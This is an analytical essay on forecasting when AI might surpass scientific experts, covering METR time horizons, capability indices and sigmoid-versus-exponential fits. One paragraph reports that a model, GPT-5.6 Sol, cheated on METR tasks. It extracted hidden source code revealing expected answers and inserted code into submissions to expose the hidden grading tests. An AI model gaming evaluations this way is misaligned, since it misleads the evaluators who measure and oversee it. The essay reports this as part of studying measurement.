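# Will AI exceed human experts in specialised scientific domains within four years?

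## What the question asks and how it can be measured

The question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed human experts in specialised scientific domains within four years of December 2026, that is, by December 2030. A specialised scientific domain is a field in which competence normally takes years of postgraduate training, such as virology, computational chemistry or number theory. The AI systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, and agents, which are language models with tools for running code and searching files. Forecasters usually measure the abilities of past systems and extend the trend. Some think these abilities are growing exponentially and will surpass those of experts. Others expect growth to level off, and a third group thinks test scores overstate what the systems can do in science.

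This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly due to the question's wording, which doesn't specify which domain, which experts, what is growing, or by when.

The domain matters because AI ability is uneven. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the Berkeley nonprofit METR tracks the abilities of AI systems, shows similar growth trends across several domains but different levels of ability. METR expects those levels to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Ability also varies within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers AI research inside the company, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. Knowing when AI will exceed experts in number theory may therefore be of little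 help in predicting when it will do so in virology.

The answer can also depend on which experts AI is compared with. A typical PhD holder is competent across a field and up to date in one part of it. A leading specialist is one of the few people who know most about a narrow problem, and a team combines several specialists who can check one another's work. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has questions written by experts from over 100 fields, so an AI system could outscore any single scientist through breadth alone and still do worse in each field than the experts who wrote its questions.

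Any comparison therefore needs a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test under stated conditions. METR's baseline comes from contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. They started each task without prior context, so METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to someone who knows the project. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and consists of METR's peers.

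The four-year deadline is hard to apply because a system can pass experts before anyone records it. METR, for example, publishes time horizons only for public models and skips some releases.

### Three levels of comparison

"Exceed" needs the most careful definition because AI systems and experts can be compared at three levels: answering questions, completing assigned tasks, and carrying out research from choosing a problem to checking the result.

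GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics, measures the ability to answer questions. The test provides each question and lists the right answer among wrong ones. Completing set tasks means working through many steps towards a goal that somebody else has specified. For example, OpenAI's agents attempted pieces of the company's research that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

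Research also requires judgment about what is worth doing. METR tested part of this judgment in its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Designing an evaluation is only a fragment of a research project, because it doesn't require carrying the design through to a result.

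The gap between set tasks and research is hard to quantify, but METR has made a rough attempt. Its researchers rated tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, with higher scores for work that is less tidy and less clearly specified. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the longer tasks in METR's original study averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR put writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15. Success on the tasks is therefore evidence about research only if ability carries over from tidy work to messy work, which has to be shown separately.

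### Why a percentage score cannot grow exponentially

A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in the same length of time, called its doubling time. A test score cannot do this for long because it cannot exceed 100%. A score of 15% that doubles every year reaches 60% after two years and cannot double again. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85% by October 2025. No later model can double that score, however able it is.

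Tests separate models only in the middle of the scoring range. At the bottom, random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and on a test without options a weak model and a much weaker one may both score zero. Models now pass through the middle quickly, and when the best of them all score near the top, the test is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the trend line cannot be extended.

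So a curve that flattens near 100% is no evidence that AI has stopped improving. Nor does a steep rise in the middle show that ability is exploding, because many questions may simply be of similar difficulty and fall at about the same time. Two measures get round the problem, at least in part. Both use the logistic function, which turns any number x, however large or small, into a value between 0 and 1:

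σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The value is one half at x = 0. It approaches 1 without reaching it as x increases, and approaches 0 as x decreases. In both cases, the idea is to treat ability as the unbounded variable x and the bounded score as its visible effect.

### The time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's measure therefore uses human time as a common scale of difficulty, from one-second chores to projects of many hours.

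METR pays people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here, t is the human time, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. If H is 4 hours and β is 0.7, the model succeeds at about 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a forecaster who cares about reliable work will get a much shorter horizon from the same curve.

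A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. When METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

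A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the available tasks limit what METR can measure. METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its horizon, and the estimate becomes imprecise when there are too few. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Human timings are also scarce for long tasks. The version that METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. The November update added much longer tasks, as well as more open-ended ones.

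### The capability index

A capability index starts from ordinary test scores instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model one number for its capability and each benchmark, or standard test, one number for its difficulty. The expected score depends on the difference between them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope specific to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one two units above should score 88%.

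Models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale if enough of the benchmarks overlap. Suppose an old model took tests 1 and 2, and a new model took tests 2 and 3. Their scores on test 2 give the distance between the two models. The new model's score on test 3 then shows how hard that test is, which also places the old model relative to a test it never took. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, looking for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they fixed both using one benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the method, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continually updated version with different units.

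The index has two weaknesses for comparing AI with experts. It averages over domains, so a single score can understate a model's ability at code and overstate its ability at images, and Ho and colleagues found such cases. It also has no human baseline. One could give chemists the same benchmarks and compute their C, but a chemist scores high on chemistry and poorly on most other things, so a single number would describe them badly. The index is best at showing whether general progress is speeding up or slowing down, while finding out whether AI has surpassed chemists requires tests in chemistry.

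### The shape of growth and the crossing of a threshold

Over the same years, the index has risen roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon has risen exponentially. These trends are consistent with each other. Ho and colleagues found that capability predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and their fitted equation implies that the horizon doubles with each gain of about 0.19 units in capability.

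Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that neither the time horizon nor the index shows the true shape of growth in AI ability. Calling that growth exponential requires a scale on which every unit is the same amount of ability, as every degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature, and nobody has such a scale for AI. If hours of time horizon were that scale, Lewis notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5 combined. The index avoids this absurd result, but its units depend on the choice of the logistic function, and other functions can fit the scores just as well. Lewis's argument seems right, and it means that "exponential" can describe growth in a stated measure, such as hours, but not growth in ability itself.

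Fortunately a forecast about experts needs less than that. It needs a measure, a level on that measure at which the experts stand, and a date. If the measure grows exponentially with a constant doubling time, the date follows from a short formula:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / present level)

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Take a present horizon of 16 hours and a target of 2,000 hours, about one working year. The target is 125 times the present level, which is just under seven doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon gets there in about 28 months, in the spring of 2029. With a doubling time of seven months it needs almost 49 months and arrives just after the end of 2030. Both are exponential growth, and only the faster one meets the deadline. (METR's own estimates in January 2026 ran from 89 to 196 days, depending on the year in which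 the trend line starts.)

AI can exceed human experts without improving exponentially. Suppose that experts score 70% on a test, and the best model scores 60% and gains five points a year. The model matches the experts in two years and is ahead in the third, although a score capped at 100% could never keep doubling. The model would still pass the experts if its progress levelled off, as long as this happened above their score, at 90% for example rather than 65%.

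In this formula, setting the target four times too low makes the forecast too early by only two doublings, or eight months at the faster pace, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole forecast in proportion. The same arithmetic applies when test results overstate what models can do. If the horizon on real scientific work were 32 times shorter than on test tasks, real work would lag by five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace, provided that both horizons grew at the same rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that they do. He compares forecasts built on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research, and finds that from June to October 2026 the horizon on real work, at 80% success, grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. On his reading, the lag is getting longer, so adding a fixed number of months would not correct a test-based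 forecast.

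## The view that growth is exponential and will carry AI past experts

People who expect AI to surpass scientific experts by 2030 argue mainly from a trend. Since 2019, the length of the tasks that the best models can complete has grown roughly exponentially, doubling every few months. The trend continued when AI companies changed how they build models. If it continued for four more years, models would be able to complete tasks longer than any expert takes on alone. People who hold this view argue that anyone who predicts a break in the trend bears the burden of proof and should be able to say what will cause it.

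### METR's measurements

The main evidence for this view is METR's time horizons, introduced in a March 2025 study. METR tested models released since early 2019 and fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends to the results. (A hyperbolic trend speeds up so sharply that it reaches infinity on a particular date.) METR reports that the exponential trend fitted much better than the other two, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

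In January 2026, METR changed 53 of its tasks, removed 15 and added 73, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling times METR calculated from the old and new tasks, for trend lines with different start dates.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
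| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(In the top row, the figure for the new tasks still relies on old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

The doubling time is shorter for each later starting date, so growth has sped up on both sets of tasks. This supports the claim that AI will soon pass experts, but it also means that growth hasn't followed one steady exponential. A forecaster has to choose between an average rate over about seven years and a rate more than twice as fast based on two years of models.

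The choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for late models made the trend line steeper, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend on 20 November 2026 with another new set of tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

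This is faster than the long-run trend implied. Early in 2026, a METR researcher calculated in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that growth at the 2019–2025 rate would take the horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A working week is about twice as long, though the two figures come from different tasks.

METR has less to gain from a steep curve than the companies whose models it tests. Philanthropies provide most of its money, and AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. But METR depends on those companies for conditional access to unreleased models. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

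### How measurement errors affect the trend

The horizon of any single model is very uncertain, as the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also says that the task set METR enlarged in January was nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. The November tasks are longer and so can measure stronger models, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

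The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times, including the attempts that people failed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

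If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice too long, but the doubling time would not change because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it affects the newest models most. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are too high, real growth has been slower than reported. Growth has been faster than reported if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, because they would have finished unusually fast and made those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for stronger hires without more data from METR.

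Cheating is a newer problem. When METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting such runs as successes would inflate the horizon, but counting them as failures could make it too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. If newer models cheat more, this choice also affects the doubling time.

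### Evidence from other measures and other fields

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less on METR's choice of tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since late 2024. The Russian news site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the gain on OpenAI's internal version has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

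Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months, very close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's update. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested. The index gives more independent support for the timing of the acceleration, since it also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026.

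Neither measure is specific to science. The main evidence that the trend extends beyond software is that METR found similar growth across fields in 2025, including scientific questions and competition mathematics. Both test how well AI answers questions, so the comparison is poor evidence about how well it does research.

Even if the horizon grows at the same rate in virology as in software, a shorter horizon in virology would delay the date. If it is 100 times shorter, virology is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at a doubling time of 3.6 months and almost four years at seven months. The longer delay would take up nearly all the time until December 2030.

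### How the trend survived changes of method

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Until about 2024, most progress seemed to come from larger pretraining. Then companies began to build reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Bengio and colleagues observed in October 2025 that the year's large gains on difficult tests had come mostly without larger training runs, and took this as a sign that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau.

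Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 support the same conclusion. They give its models' perplexity after pretraining alone, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

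If this reading is right, one source of progress stalled for almost three years while the time horizon grew from a few minutes to several hours. A forecaster who noticed the stall in 2024 and predicted a plateau would have been wrong. Moore's law is the usual precedent. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, predicted that the density of components on chips would keep doubling, and The Indian Express notes that this held for more than 50 years.

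But the horizon began to double faster at about the time reasoning models arrived, so their effect on the growth rate may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that this slowdown had not happened by November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, probably because AI now assists the company's research.

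### Four more years of growth

The extrapolation can start from 40 hours, the working week reported for METR's new tasks. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure using Anthropic's internal capability index, estimating that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

There are 48 months from December 2026 to December 2030. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that makes 13.3 doublings:

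40 hours × 2^13.3 ≈ 400,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about 200 working years. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles only 6.9 times in four years and reaches about 4,600 hours, or 2.3 working years. At METR's rate for models released since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, it reaches about 45 working years.

The claim that four more years of growth will carry AI past any expert therefore depends on the growth rate. A horizon of 200 working years is five times a long career, but one of 2.3 years is shorter than most doctorates. The 200-year figure is also hard to interpret, because no one could be timed on a task that long. It makes more sense to ask when the horizon would pass the length of projects familiar to scientists.

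| Length of task | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.1 | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year | 5.6 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Four-year doctorate | 7.6 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Forty-year career | 11.0 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2033 |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success on tasks like METR's, and scientists who rely on a result usually need better odds. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If that gap of 3.4 doublings stayed the same, the dates for 80% success would be a year later than those in the table at the faster rate and two years later at the slower one.

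It is unclear whether the growth trend is the same at 50% and 80% success rates. METR says the two trends are very similar, but a reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* thought that growth in the 80% chart seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower rate after OpenAI's o3 model of April 2025.

OpenAI's figures on its own research also suggest that the 50% horizon can grow much faster than the 80% horizon. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

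This calculation is rough because it uses two points for each month and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they give to agents as the models improved. Still, the calculation may explain why Naam, who looks at 80% success, sees slow growth in the same company where others see fast growth. The agents may be getting much better at long tasks they used to fail without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

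### Who has to explain a break in the trend

One reason to put the burden of proof on doubters is that past predictions of what AI could not do have been wrong. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that until about ten years earlier it was easy to name things that most people did effortlessly and AI did badly, such as identifying an object in a picture or transcribing speech. AI then matched people on the long-standing tests of these abilities, and it caught up with experts on many newer tests much sooner than expected. Karnofsky concludes that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, and that for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that AI will soon do it.

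This is a good argument against confident claims that AI will never manage some particular task, but a weaker one about when it will. People who accept all of Karnofsky's examples can still disagree about the probability, since "a real chance" of AI passing virologists soon is compatible with a 30% chance by 2030.

METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no slowing in growth. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so before growth slows, tiny differences in the data can put the curve's ceiling almost anywhere. METR therefore considers an S-shaped curve a poor fit, although some critics have refitted its data with one. But the same uncertainty means that data from before a slowdown cannot rule out a ceiling below the level of experts.

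Those who predict continued growth also have to explain their forecasts, and how much they have to explain depends on the rate they choose. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Reaching a working week in November 2026 took about 9.4 doublings in 44 months, or one every 4.7 months, if the different sets of tasks are comparable. A forecast of 200 working years by the end of 2030 needs 13.3 doublings in 48 months, so growth would have to be faster over the next four years than it has been since GPT-4. For a forecast of 2.3 working years, growth would have to slow considerably. Simply extending the rate since GPT-4 gives roughly 24 working years.

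*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, will arrive in the late 2020s; the fast growth will slow significantly in 2026 or 2027; or models will reach the top of METR's and Epoch's measures without being AGI. Its author thought a slowdown most likely. Anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive in the late 2020s must therefore expect a slowdown or think that the measures miss something essential.

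### What holders of this view predict for science

OpenAI has the most definite target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting it would not by itself show that AI had passed experts in biology or chemistry. Much AI research is done on computers and produces results that software can check, while those fields also depend on slow physical experiments. OpenAI sells AI models and benefits if customers and investors believe the target, but it said alongside its November figures that people are still central to its research.

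When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said that the model surpassed top human intelligence in some domains and that he was most excited to see what scientific discoveries people would make with it. His remark appears in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which also says that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. Brown named neither the domains nor the experts, and he advertised the price of a subscription in the same message.

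Anthropic's best-known prediction is about biology. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Once it existed, he expected it to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. His estimate allows for the time experiments take, so even he expected the results to come years after the AI. Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells AI models, and Newsroom America notes that Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time.

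Epoch AI's forecast is more modest. Its 2025 report on AI in 2030, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extended existing trends and predicted AI that could write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians formalise proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology lab procedures. These are the abilities of a very good assistant, since most of them involve answering questions and completing set tasks, and a scientist using them could still choose the problems and judge the results.

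Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) goes further, arguing that recent rates of progress pointed to models with expert-level knowledge in every field by 2028, able to reason better than people and to complete projects of several weeks on their own. Todd's organisation encourages people to work on the risks of AI, so its advice is more persuasive if AGI is close. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending on computing at the present rate much beyond 2030, so Todd expects AI either to reach AGI by about then or to improve much more slowly afterwards.

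## The view that growth will level off

No quantity can keep doubling forever, so AI's growth must slow at some point. That alone is little help in forecasting 2030, because growth could slow next year or in thirty years, and a slowdown after AI has passed human experts would not change the answer. People who expect a plateau therefore need reasons to think that growth will slow soon and level off below expert level.

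In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's own data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They did not claim to refute METR, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in it they still disclaim any rigorous forecast of their own.

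### A sigmoid fitted to the time horizons

A sigmoid is the S-shaped curve that the logistic function traces, and its inflection point is the moment at which it stops speeding up and begins to slow. METR considered a sigmoid in its 2025 study and found an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues took 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

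h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here, h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set how steeply the curve rises and when. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. If this fit is right, the rapid growth that began in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was the steep, nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

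Growth slowed a little in 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time-horizon estimates as 92 minutes for o3, 110 for xAI's Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. METR later estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. From o3 to Codex Max, the doubling time was almost nine months, compared with an average of seven months since 2019. But only three of the 15 models came out after 6 June 2025, so the evidence that growth had begun to level off was weak.

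A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the inflection date also implies the ceiling. On that date, 6 June 2025, the longest horizon was between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110, which puts the ceiling at about three and a half hours. If this estimate had been right, AI would have levelled off at tasks that take half a working day, far less than any research project takes.

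### Why the fit errors are not comparable

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and METR's horizons. The error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, those errors correspond to typical gaps of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The comparison is unfair to METR's curve because it measures error in raw minutes. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimise that error, whereas METR chose its exponential to minimise error in the logarithm of the horizon, which measures how far off a curve is in proportional terms. A curve that gives 1 minute for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes is wrong by a factor of four, but its squared error in minutes is only 9. A curve that gives GPT-5 a horizon of 123 minutes instead of 137 is only 10% too low, yet its squared error is 196. A comparison in raw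 minutes therefore depends almost entirely on how well each curve fits the newest models. A sigmoid with a ceiling of three and a half hours that passes through Codex Max gives GPT-4 a horizon of about half a minute, when METR's estimate was several minutes, but that miss adds little to the sigmoid's error in raw minutes.

The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while METR's exponential has two. An extra parameter usually lets a curve fit existing data more closely, whether or not it predicts new data any better. Ge and colleagues had no models left out of the fitting on which to test their predictions. They acknowledge all of this and call for better ways to compare forecasts.

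### Growth as a product of two technologies

Their second model gives a reason why growth might look exponential for years and then stop. It treats a language model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what the model can do without working through a problem at length, and "reasoning" is how well it works through one. For a model that doesn't reason, the bracket is 1 and only the base counts. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a good base model and makes a good one much better. They model each as a separate sigmoid over time. In their fit, the base's inflection point is 21 November 2024, about two months after o1-preview, and reasoning's is 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about the start of July 2026 and then flattens.

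The explanation behind the model is that base models improved exponentially while developers could cheaply enlarge them, then stalled as the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning began to add gains at about that time, which kept overall growth going. Those gains would also begin to stall in 2026, and growth would end unless researchers found another improvement as large.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of any number of sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. The product grows exponentially at first. Its growth slows each time one of the sigmoids flattens, but it levels off only when the last one has flattened. With three sigmoids whose inflections are four units of time apart, the growth rate is about 3 per unit before the first inflection, 2 between the first and second, 1 between the second and third, and about 0.1 two units after the third. Someone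 watching the middle of this process would see steady growth and no obvious sign that it was about to end.

The theorem shows that METR's data could have come from a process that is close to stopping. It gives no evidence that they did, because it assumes that no new technologies will be added to a fixed list. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is built into the model and leave it to experts in the field to judge the chance of another breakthrough. The theorem also fits METR's data poorly in one respect, since it has growth slowing from one inflection to the next, whereas METR found that growth sped up from about 2024. The fitted model avoids this problem because its reasoning component contributes nothing until reasoning models appear.

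Ge and colleagues tried other shapes for the two parts. The error was 204 with sigmoids, 512 with splines (flexible curves) and 2,875 with exponentials, which they took as a sign that, within their model, sigmoid growth is more plausible. But the exponential version turns into METR's own curve, whose error was 340, if γ₂ is close to zero, so it could not have done much worse than 340 if it had been chosen to minimise this error. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted all three versions to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks and only afterwards measured the error in minutes. The ranking of the three shapes may therefore reflect the fitting method as much as the way AI improved.

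### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A ceiling would be hard to detect before growth had clearly slowed, even with a fair comparison of errors. The table gives the horizons, in minutes, for three models of progress that all start at one minute and at first double at the same rate. One has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), one has a ceiling of 100,000 minutes (about ten working months), and one has no ceiling.

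| Time, in early doubling times | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 255 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 3,935 | 4,096 |
| 14 | 943 | 14,077 | 16,384 |

The lowest curve reaches its inflection at about the tenth step. At the sixth, four doubling times earlier, it is only 6% below the other two, although one of them will end up a hundred times higher. At the eighth step the gap is 20%, which measurement errors easily hide. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction alone cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on early ones. A forecaster who made the same mistake at the eighth step in the table could confuse a ceiling of two working days with one of ten months.

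Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that very different values of a parameter fit the data almost equally well. This is also why METR did not fit a sigmoid. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a similar test with four shapes of growth in ability, one of them an S-curve with a ceiling. The forecasts differed greatly, and the data gave little reason to prefer any of the four, so the choice between them depended mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Ge and colleagues could reply that the inflection had already passed, which would make the ceiling much easier to estimate, but that reply depends on the same three models from the second half of 2025.

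Measuring AI progress by how long tasks take humans also affects the shape of the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a tenfold increase. A model series that improved at a constant rate would have moved quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then appeared to slow down. The best models passed 30 minutes at the end of 2024, so some slowing in 2025 would have been likely even if the underlying progress had been steady.

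### What happened after the forecast

Later models soon exceeded the ceiling of three and a half hours.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | about 6 hours | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours | 4.6 |
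| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about 40 hours | 11 |

METR added the first of these, Claude Opus 4.5, to its tracker on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues' list of models ends with Codex Max. Including Opus 4.5 would have been a severe test, since its horizon was well above their ceiling.

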